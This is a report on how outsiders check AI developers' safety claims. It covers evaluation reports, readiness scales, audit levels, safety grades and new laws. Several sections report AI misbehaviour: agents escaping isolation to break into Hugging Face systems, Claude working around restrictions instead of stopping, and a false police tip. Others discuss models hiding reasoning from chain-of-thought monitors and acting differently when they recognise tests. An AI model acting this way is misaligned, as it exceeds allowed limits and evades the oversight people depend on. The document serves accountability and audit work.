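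Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, examined companies' reports on tests of their models' dangerous capabilities for AI Lab Watch, a website that follows AI companies' safety practices. His main complaint was that companies published scores without explaining why those scores indicated safety. OpenAI's o3 model, for example, matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests and did well on the other. OpenAI concluded that its models could not yet help novices create known biological threats but were close to being able to. It did not explain how it had reached that conclusion or what result would have changed it. Stein-Perlman made similar objections to reports by Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

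He also argued that companies often failed to get a model's best performance. On one set of AI research tasks, Anthropic measured a score of 0.21 for a model that had scored 0.51 when tested by METR, an independent testing organisation. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on a similar test, then recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. The number of attempts matters because a model that succeeds 10 percent of the time has a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries.

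When other researchers repeated some of Meta's computer security tests with better methods, the score on one set rose from 5 to 100 percent. Stein-Perlman agreed with Meta that its model was not dangerous, but Meta's reasoning did not support that conclusion.

Readers of the post raised several objections:

- One asked who decides what counts as a good test. Stein-Perlman had not set a standard, although a company can explain its reasoning without one.
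- Another defended Anthropic's high thresholds on the grounds that short tests exaggerate practical usefulness, because real projects require long memory and continuous learning. This is a reasonable argument for a high threshold, but the same reader agreed that Anthropic should have explained its reasoning.
- A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum's copy asked why companies would publish anything that did not benefit them. If that is right, better reports will require outside pressure.

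Stein-Perlman himself doubted that such tests had much influence on companies' decisions.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares company reports with a list of reporting criteria. OpenAI's report on o3 fully or partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one biology test and 8 of 22 for another. Google's best result for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 5 of 19, and Anthropic's best for Claude Opus 4 was 11 of 23. These counts measure how much the companies disclosed and don't show whether their conclusions were right.

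Some of the criticism is now out of date, because in the Astra system card OpenAI published an "indicative threshold" for each of its newer biology tests, so readers can see which result would have caused concern. On a test of predicting how mutations affect a protein, Astra scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60. OpenAI said the threshold was difficult to set and based it on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Readers still have to trust those experts that 0.60 is the right threshold.

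The score on another of OpenAI's tests depended heavily on how unanswered questions were treated, as ShotSpotter's results did on the treatment of unconfirmed alerts. Astra answered 63 percent of a set of practical biology questions correctly, below the expert baseline of 80 percent, and refused many of the others. Counting every refusal as correct raised the score to 90 percent. OpenAI used the higher figure, which is the cautious choice because a high score on this test indicates danger.

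Developers have also begun to rely on safeguards to justify releasing some models. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level for computer security. Weak evidence about safeguards therefore matters more for such models than it did in 2025.

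### What developers do not publish about agents

OpenAI and Anthropic publish far more than most companies. The AI Agent Index, a research project led by the University of Cambridge, looked at 30 leading agents using public information and correspondence with their developers. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* summarises the results, which cover information available up to the end of 2025:

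- Four agents had a system card of their own: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.
- For 25 agents, the developer had not disclosed internal safety results.
- For 23 agents, there were no data from outside testing.
- Only three agents supported watermarks on generated media.

Agents that browse the web operated with the most autonomy and had the largest gaps in safety-related information, with 64 percent missing, compared with 43 percent for chat agents.

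Many developers rely on the safety documents of the underlying model, which often comes from another company. Leon Staufer, who led the update, argued that this is not enough, because an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and planning. A model that gives safe answers in a chat window may still make an unauthorised purchase when it has access to a browser and a credit card. GAO's experts likewise distinguished between testing a detector's algorithm and testing the whole system.

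The index measures disclosure, so a developer that tested its agent thoroughly but published nothing would look the same as one that never tested it, and customers cannot tell the two apart either.

### Readiness levels for AI

Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026), in *RAIL*, explain why an assumption behind the nine-step readiness scale, that a device that worked last year will work this year, fails for AI. A model's behaviour depends on data and can get worse when conditions change, so a system that passed in the laboratory may fail unpredictably in use. The paper also reviews several attempts to adapt the scale.

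In *Machine Learning Technology Readiness Levels*, Lavin and colleagues use a scale of ten levels, from 0 to 9. People from several disciplines review a project before it moves up a level, and a standard card records its status. The scale also has "switchbacks", which are planned returns to a lower level when a team discovers a problem or changes an important part.

Other researchers have added their own rules for rating readiness. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues tie each level to a stated range of tasks, since a narrow tool can be ready while a general version is still at the research stage. Eljasik-Swoboda and colleagues rate aspects such as the algorithm and the data separately, then give the whole project the lowest of those ratings. Browne and colleagues developed a scale that counts risks specific to AI, and found that commercial products at level 9 could fall to level 1 on it. Vasquez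 and colleagues combine several of these ideas and reserve level 9 for systems whose operators monitor them for declining performance. They tested their method on graduate theses, so it remains unproven for a commercial model's safeguards.

A safeguard's maturity level can fall when a developer releases a new model, even if nobody changes the safeguard. This can happen with chain-of-thought monitoring. OpenAI tested how well its models could follow arbitrary instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as writing only in lowercase letters. Among chains of thought of similar length, GPT-5.5 Thinking succeeded 1.7 percent of the time, Sol 16.1 percent and Astra 60.9 percent. A model with more control over its written reasoning may be better able to hide its intentions, so a detection rate measured on GPT-5.5 Thinking is poor evidence of how well monitoring would work on Astra.

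OpenAI's researchers had foreseen this risk. Several of them co-wrote a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. With Astra, OpenAI measured the decline and published it, as a developer should when a safety tool gets worse. It also found that a specialised monitor with access to both actions and reasoning caught nearly all the sabotage that testers had instructed Astra to attempt. The monitoring system in everyday use did less well because it sometimes failed to give such cases the urgent rating that alerts the security team.

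Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI trains and adjusts its activation-monitoring classifiers separately for each one. A developer that releases a new model every few months has little time to build an operating record for any version.

A level can also fall when a model recognises that it is being tested. Levels 5 and 6 require a test in a "relevant environment", but an environment that the model identifies as artificial may not be relevant to its behaviour elsewhere. Suppose that a model misbehaves in a share *r* of situations it believes are real, always behaves well when it recognises a test, and recognises a share *a* of tests. Testers will then observe misbehaviour at the rate

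*r* × (1 − *a*)

If the model recognises half of the tests, the true rate is twice the observed rate, rising to 20 times if it recognises 95 percent. Testers cannot measure the share of recognised tests directly, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra voiced suspicion that it was being tested in 41.1 percent of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6 percent at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it observed were not substantial evidence in either direction. A model might also attack a simulated target because it knows the target is fake, which would make the model look worse than it is. The UK AI Security Institute raised this possibility about its own tests of Astra.

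Sheahan (2026) wrote in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, that some failures appear only once a model is exposed to the full range of real use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example from that July, when a model trained for long tasks failed during limited internal use in new ways that the existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests.

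### Two promises with dates

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to solve, within four years, the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by that July. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company, and OpenAI disbanded the team.

OpenAI's promise was unusually easy to check because the company had said that a solution would include evidence that convinced other researchers. By that standard, the problem remains unsolved as of December 2026. Before Astra's release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the journalist Alex Heath that the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", as quoted in the newsletter thezvi. OpenAI had paused Astra's training for two weeks and put a larger training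 run on hold. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that chain-of-thought monitoring had "no good substitute now", according to Transformer.

OpenAI will probably miss its deadline, because it has only seven months left to find a solution and persuade sceptical researchers that it works. The best reason to think it could still succeed is that its 2023 plan relied on AI to do much of the research, and AI has become much better at such work. In a test based on 41 real faults in OpenAI's research experiments, Astra scored 78 percent, although the original researchers had needed hours or days for each fault. But finding a known fault is easier than proving that a system smarter than its examiners has no faults.

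Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set a narrower goal in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wanted interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. His evidence included an exercise in which some Anthropic researchers planted a fault in a model and other teams looked for it. Several teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. This was the kind of blind test that BioWatch and ShotSpotter lacked, but a single planted fault could not establish a detection rate.

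The public evidence in late 2026 still falls well short of the goal. In February, Bengio and colleagues judged that methods for monitoring a model's internal computation were not robust or reliable. OpenAI's activation classifiers show that such methods can be useful in a commercial product, but they target particular kinds of harmful content, not most problems. OpenAI lists broader activation monitoring among the alternatives it is still investigating.

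Amodei's deadline has not passed, and "by 2027" could mean either the start or the end of that year. "Reliably" and "most" also need to be defined with numbers. Anthropic could test the claim by planting 20 different faults in models and asking teams to find them with interpretability tools alone. If the teams found 15, that would support the claim that the tools can find most faults with 95 percent confidence, at least for faults like the planted ones.

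OpenAI also promised in the Astra system card that it would not accept a further decline in monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it had new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. The company plans to explain its approach in the coming months. Until it names the limit, outsiders cannot tell whether a later model has crossed it.

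## Who can check an AI developer's claims and what the checks have found

Even if OpenAI sets a precise limit on the decline in monitoring, someone outside the company will need to be able to check whether its models stay within that limit. When GAO audited the radiation monitors, it had a legal right to see the department's records, no stake in the program and freedom to publish. It also worked for Congress, which could withhold money until the evidence improved. Most of those who check AI developers lack at least two of these advantages.

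### When agencies refuse an auditor

An auditor's legal right to information does not guarantee that the auditor will get it. Between March 2025 and September 2026, GAO tried to find out how six agencies had protected their computer systems while teams from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting initiative, worked there. GAO established that the teams could use more than 23 systems at four agencies, but not how much access they had to those systems.

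FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* reports that three agencies cited ongoing lawsuits or the nature of the information as reasons for withholding it. The general counsel of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration argued that GAO had no authority to conduct an audit requested by a committee's senior minority member. The Small Business Administration did not identify the systems and gave no reason. GAO replied that it had a statutory right to the information and had routinely obtained and protected similar records.

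In another review, published in August 2026, GAO asked 25 agencies for records on DOGE staff. Ten sent nothing or answered too late, according to MeriTalk. NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Keeps Ghosting Its Congressional Watchdog* reports that GAO also complained of regular delays under President Biden, at the Department of Education in 2024, and had to ask members of Congress to intervene. GAO told FedScoop that the "vast majority of agencies" still cooperate. But Democrats had requested the DOGE security audit, and as the minority party at the time, they could not easily make an agency's budget depend on its answers.

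### Checking by permission

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test AI models. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with both as voluntary. Governments fund both bodies, so they don't depend on developers for fees, but a developer could stop giving them early access.

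AISI has still published results unfavourable to developers. In September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often in simulations than earlier OpenAI models did. Earlier that month, OpenAI had said that Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI replayed everyday programming tasks, while AISI looked for one kind of serious misconduct in unusual situations, so both findings can be true.

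CAISI's 2025 testing of ChatGPT Agent shows how much a test's findings depend on the time testers have. Its experts found two security flaws and at first thought an attacker could not use them. After further analysis, they combined the flaws with an attack on the AI agent itself, and the combined attack worked about half the time.

Nonprofit evaluators negotiate the terms of their access with the company they review. In October 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety nonprofits, reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each had sent one researcher for a three-week review that summer. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They worked under escort, on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises.

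The public got only a broad summary of the 61-page report that OpenAI received. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators, METR and Redwood, could not independently disclose what it had removed. The company said it had fixed the faults affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because a complete list of faults would help an attacker, and developers worry that reviewers will take secrets to rivals. But readers of the summary cannot tell how much the redactions matter. One remedy is to give the full report to people who do not work for the company's managers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests boards and, in some cases, regulators.

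The US government can stop a release, which none of these evaluators can do. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its public release in June 2026. The department issued the order as an export-control directive and cited national security. The order was not a finding that Anthropic had misdescribed the model's safeguards.

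The table compares GAO with the people and organisations that check AI developers.

| Checker | Right of access | Independence | Freedom to publish | Power over money or release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO, for federal agencies | By law, though some agencies refuse | Works for Congress | Yes | Through Congress |
| Government AI institutes | By voluntary agreement | Governments pay them, but they need developers' cooperation | AISI publishes favourable and unfavourable results | None of their own |
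| Nonprofit evaluators | By contract | They need developers' permission to return | Depends on the contract | None |
| Graders who use public documents | None | They don't need developers' permission | Yes | None, apart from bad publicity |
| Regulators and state attorneys general | By subpoena or court order | Independent of developers, but open to political pressure | Limited while a case is open | Can seek penalties and court orders |

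### Four levels of assurance

Because reviews differ so much, readers learn little from the bare statement that outsiders have checked a model. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how far a reader can rely on an auditor's conclusion. Unlike a high readiness level, a high assurance level is not a favorable rating of the product, since an auditor could establish with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor.

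| Level | Time and rough cost | Evidence the auditor needs | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Access to several versions of the model, with safety filters on and off; some internal documents; written statements from the company | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
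| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to the model's internal workings; samples of training and testing logs; decision records; past incidents; interviews across the company | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring; internal messages about safety; authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself, or collusion between several parties |
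| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs; inspection of hardware; unannounced visits; several separate audit teams | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

Suppose a developer states in a system card that its biology filter blocked nearly all dangerous answers in internal tests. At level 1, an auditor sends the model dangerous questions, compares its answers with the filter on and off, and mostly trusts the company's account of its own tests. At level 2, the auditor repeats some of those tests, which could expose a company that published only its best results, and checks that the model under review is the one customers use. At level 3, the auditor watches for later changes to the filter. At level 4, the auditor also has to rule out that the company has falsified the logs or is secretly running an unfiltered copy of the model.

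Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for all developers of the most capable models, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they considered only level 1 achievable immediately. They expected level 2 to be practical by mid-2026, and the two highest levels in 2027 at the earliest, if investment began soon. In the METR and Redwood review of OpenAI, the researchers' access to code and staff resembled level 2, but the review lasted three weeks, which is typical of level 1.

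Brundage and colleagues warn that even a correct audit finding may become misleading within days or weeks if the developer changes the model or the software around it. They therefore want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds and to withdraw it automatically when those conditions end. A developer could not then cite an audit of one model as evidence about its successor.

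An auditor has a reason to be lenient if the developer chooses and pays it. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. At level 3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay. They also propose a public body to oversee the auditors, like the one for accounting firms in the United States. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and might benefit from more demand for audits, so the paper's cost and feasibility estimates need close examination. This possible conflict of interest does not weaken the paper's argument that a company should not be the only judge of its own safety.

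### Grades from public documents

Staff at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, gathered evidence on nine AI companies for its Summer 2026 index. They collected it up to 3 June from published documents, news reports and outside tests, and also sent each company a 35-question survey. They sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. Seven experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged the grades.

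| Company | Grade | Score (A = 4.0) | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No |

The letter grades make some small differences look larger. OpenAI fell from C+ to C between the winter and summer editions, but its summer score was only 0.02 below the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+. The institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether the experts all gave a C or some gave a B and others a D.

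The five companies that answered the survey also took the top five places. If answering were unrelated to score, the chance of this would be 1 in 126. Careful companies may be more willing to answer questions, but answering also helps a company's score directly, because it gives the experts more evidence and because taking part is itself one of the indicators. A company can therefore score low because it didn't answer, as well as because its practices are poor.

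The graders did not check the companies' claims against internal records, so the grades are not an audit. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual claims and "must assume official reports are truthful". If a developer falsely reported that it had tested a safeguard, the graders might give it credit for the test. The graders also chose how much weight to give each indicator, and some indicators concern policy rather than safety tests, such as whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence.

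Anyone can still use public documents to check whether a company has changed a promise, by comparing dated versions of its policy as GAO did with the budget requests for CAARS. The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels.

### A government test that supported OpenAI's rating

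OpenAI rates two of its own models, GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, "Critical" for computer security. In the company's 2025 Preparedness Framework, that level includes a model that can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes an outside test of that ability. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI built it over five months with help from the security firm SpecterOps. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI said the results supported OpenAI's rating of both newer models.

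GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, which shows with 95 percent confidence that it succeeds at least 78 percent of the time, by the same calculation that set limits for the radiation monitors. That limit applies only to the network tested, and other networks could be harder. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several conditions that helped the models: no security staff were watching or responding, some Windows protections were off, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided.

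Three months earlier, the private tester Irregular had reached a more reserved conclusion. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that attackers using the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. "Hardened" has no fixed meaning, so the two testers may have set targets of different difficulty. The time allowed can also change the result. GPT-6 Astra's median successful attempt on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, and AISI has found in other work that raising the limit on computing power changes how capable a model appears.

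OpenAI's rating is well supported because a government body reached the same view using its own test. The rating was also the cautious choice, though it partly served the company's interest, since a reputation for powerful models attracts customers as well as regulatory scrutiny.

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for its tests, so it did not test whether those safeguards would stop a criminal using the public version. Readers still depend heavily on OpenAI's own figures for that. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the model refused 91.5 percent of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, which leaves about one in 12 for other safeguards to catch. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November and published its findings about two weeks after the model went on sale, so early customers did not have those findings when they bought it.

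### What developers disclose about their own agents

OpenAI and Anthropic have also published unfavourable evidence about themselves. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that when the company tested its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards, the models got past the controls meant to isolate them. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and, without being told to target it, the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

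Anthropic made a similar disclosure that month in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). During tests and internal work, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

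These admissions are good evidence that the incidents happened, because a company has little reason to invent its own failures. They are weaker evidence of how serious the incidents were, because the company chooses how to describe them. In one case, a Claude model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". A company can also use an admission to support a policy argument, as OpenAI did when it used the Hugging Face incident to call for stronger standards across the industry, which would also bind its competitors.

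A list of incidents also doesn't show how often a system fails, since a careless developer may publish no cases while one with good monitoring publishes 19.

An outside reviewer with access to a company's activity logs could estimate how many incidents it had missed. Suppose that the company finds 20 incidents and the reviewer, searching separately, finds 15, of which 10 are also on the company's list. The company has then caught 10 of the reviewer's 15, or two-thirds. If it catches two-thirds of all incidents, the total is

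20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

Together the two searches found 25 different incidents, so about 5 remain undiscovered. Biologists use this method to count fish in a lake. The method works only if the searches are independent. If both rely on the same monitor, they will tend to find the same incidents, and the estimate will be too low.

Organisations that check AI developers' claims can have incidents too. AISI disclosed that AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during one of its routine cyber tests. It later published an analysis of the failure and described its security changes.

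### Laws on what developers may say

California has the most direct legal rule on developers' safety statements. *California SB 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of the most capable models, which it calls frontier models. Under the law, a developer ["shall not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk"] from its models or about how it manages that risk. The ban also covers a large developer's statements about whether it follows its own published safety framework. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

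The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Many maturity claims are not about such risks. For example, OpenAI's description of Astra as the world's most aligned model is not clearly about catastrophic risk. Unlike the federal advertising rule, the ban does not require developers to have evidence before they make a claim.

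Large developers must publish the results of their catastrophic risk assessments and disclose the involvement of outside evaluators, "if any", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). A company can comply by reporting that no outsider took part. A large developer that makes a banned statement or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. This makes voluntary promises enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to keep them vague, because a prosecutor can more easily prove that a company missed a numerical target than that it failed to take "appropriate" care.

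In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance. The group expects the state to rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits starting in 2030, a date chosen to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly. Legislators later removed the requirement, according to another analysis for the California Legislature.

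A commenter on *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* raised a different objection, that companies are now safest not talking about catastrophic risk at all. This is plausible for interviews and blog posts, where nobody has to mention the subject. It is less of a problem for system cards, because large developers still have to publish their risk assessments.

SB 53 also requires developers to report certain incidents to the state. According to Mayer Brown (2025), these include loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to evade monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. A model's false tip to the police would probably not qualify, so the public may learn of such incidents only if the developer chooses to disclose them.

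The governor signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, but the law does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) summarises one provision as a "Prohibition on False or Misleading Statements". Every frontier developer will also have to publish a report with each new model, including details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. The details required of all developers do not include safety test results, though large developers must also publish their safety protocols. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation.

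Developers can sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding law. Signatories whose models pose the greatest risks agree to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test those models. They can skip external testing if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they have searched and found no suitable evaluator.

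The AI Act gives the European Commission powers closer to those of a public auditor. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model and restrict its sale. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, for supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". These enforcement powers date only from August 2026, so there is little record of their use.

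### Investigations and lawsuits

The US Federal Trade Commission is using its existing powers over unfair and deceptive business practices to investigate AI companies. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026). It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, 2026) reported that the agency also wanted testimony from Anthropic's executives and from people at other AI companies. A subpoena is a demand for evidence and does not mean that a company has broken the law.

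State attorneys general have taken OpenAI to court over ChatGPT's safety. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". The states have yet to prove their allegations, and OpenAI's reply also needs evidence.

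A lawsuit could produce some of that evidence, because courts can order a company to hand over internal test results and messages that a voluntary evaluator can't demand. A trial could then make them public. But if OpenAI settles, as the weapons-scanner company Evolv did with the Federal Trade Commission, the public may never learn which allegations were true.

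## How to write a maturity statement that an auditor could confirm

Someone writing a maturity statement can gather the evidence for it before people rely on the claim, whereas investigators and courts usually look for that evidence only afterward. GAO's guide to technology readiness assessments divides the work into five steps: plan the assessment and choose a team, identify the critical technologies, assess them, write the report, and use the findings. The full process is meant for major funding decisions, and managers can run shorter assessments of their own in between.

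### Where each step can inflate the result

GAO does not measure how often each step goes wrong, but its warnings and case studies suggest a likely source of inflation in each.

The first step is to choose the assessors. The program manager drafts the plan and usually recruits the team, so the people who built a technology can easily end up judging it. GAO recommends three to five experts from outside the program, such as university researchers or retired specialists, who sign statements of independence. If a field is too small to supply outsiders, a separate board can review the team's methods and findings. The plan should also settle how many tests are enough, how to record disagreements and what counts as success, because a manager who sets the pass mark after seeing the results can choose one that the technology has already met.

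The second step is to identify the critical technologies, those that are both essential and new in some way. The team divides the system into parts and asks whether anyone has modified each part, whether it will operate in a different environment from before, and whether a poor understanding of it could raise the cost. A narrow definition of "critical" can exclude risky parts from the assessment.

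The Navy made this mistake in its 2015 assessment of the Columbia class, a $126 billion program to build 12 ballistic missile submarines. In December 2017, GAO reported that the Navy had failed to identify several technologies as critical and had therefore understated the technical risk. The Navy had used a more restrictive definition of a critical technology than GAO's (Oakley, 2018, *Using GAO's Technology Readiness Assessment Guide*). The technologies that still needed development and testing included the submarine's power system, reactor and missile compartment. Even if every rating in the Navy's assessment was correct, Congress may not have been fully informed of the risk, because the assessment did not rate the technologies the Navy left off its list.

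The Army overlooked some critical technologies in its Crusader artillery program partly because it had used them for years. GAO therefore asks teams to record why they left each technology off their list of critical ones. But listing every technology diverts money from those that most need work.

In the third step, assessors can inflate a rating by accepting an easy test as a realistic one. Organisations disagree about what "relevant environment" and "operational environment" mean, so the label alone does not show whether a test was realistic. GAO wants assessors to interview the testers, check what they tested and where, and record how the conditions differed from real use. If the evidence is too weak, the team can decline to assign a level.

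Averaging can also hide a weak part. If five parts of a system are at level 8 on the readiness scale and one is at level 3, the average is about 7. Under GAO's rule, a group of technologies gets the level of its least mature member, which here is 3.

The fourth step is the report. Managers check its facts before it goes to decision-makers, and they can use that check to negotiate a better rating. GAO's remedy is to log every correction and have managers who disagree respond in writing with their evidence. The report should also cite the chapter or page of each test document, because an auditor can't look up a vague reference to "test results".

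In the fifth step, decision-makers may learn that a technology is immature and assume that it will mature on schedule. GAO calls this unacceptable. It recommends a maturation plan that gives the tasks, the cost, the results needed for the next level, and the point at which the program will switch to a backup or stop. Decision-makers can also rely on a rating for too long. Experts told GAO that a rating stays valid for one to six months, depending on how quickly the technology changes. A rating can also fall, as it did in one US weather satellite program when further tests showed that a technology was less mature than previously thought.

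### What the Department of Homeland Security's guide left out

In 2021 GAO compared the department's assessment guide with eight of GAO's 29 recommended practices. The guide met four, partly met three and did not meet the one that calls for an independent and objective team. Its instructions covered planning an assessment's purpose, resources and schedule, but not handling dissenting views, and it did not require independence agreements. It also did not include a possible effect on cost or schedule, or harmful interactions with other systems, as reasons to treat a technology as critical.

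These gaps mattered for BD21, the planned replacement for the BioWatch air samplers, because its sensors had to work with a new and unproven algorithm. No rule in the guide prevented the algorithm's developers from rating it themselves. GAO did not find that they had, since the program had not yet carried out any assessments.

GAO was checking the guide's text, and it counted a practice as "met" if the guide clearly identified it and explained how to apply it. The department could therefore correct every fault by rewriting the guide. The department rewrote it, and GAO closed that recommendation in 2022. But GAO reported that, as of March 2024, the department had not shown that it was conducting such assessments before key decisions.

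### Reporting standards for AI tests

Researchers have proposed similar standards for AI evaluations, the tests that developers and outsiders run on AI models. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compares many of these standards and classes STREAM and Audit Cards as partial reporting frameworks, which specify some of what a report should contain. Neither provides a standard format for recording individual test runs or for describing the benchmark, the set of questions or tasks in the test.

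Evaluation Cards are meant to bring these pieces together so that readers can trace a score to the exact test behind it. If a company reports that a model scored 0.994 on "MATH", for example, the card shows which version of the benchmark and which group of questions the company used, and how it counted correct answers. It also shows who reported the score, which settings are missing and whether other testers got a different result.

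Reuel and colleagues applied the format to more than 100,000 published results from 5,816 models. For 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, the report lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2 percent of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported results. In about half of the cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5 percent threshold.

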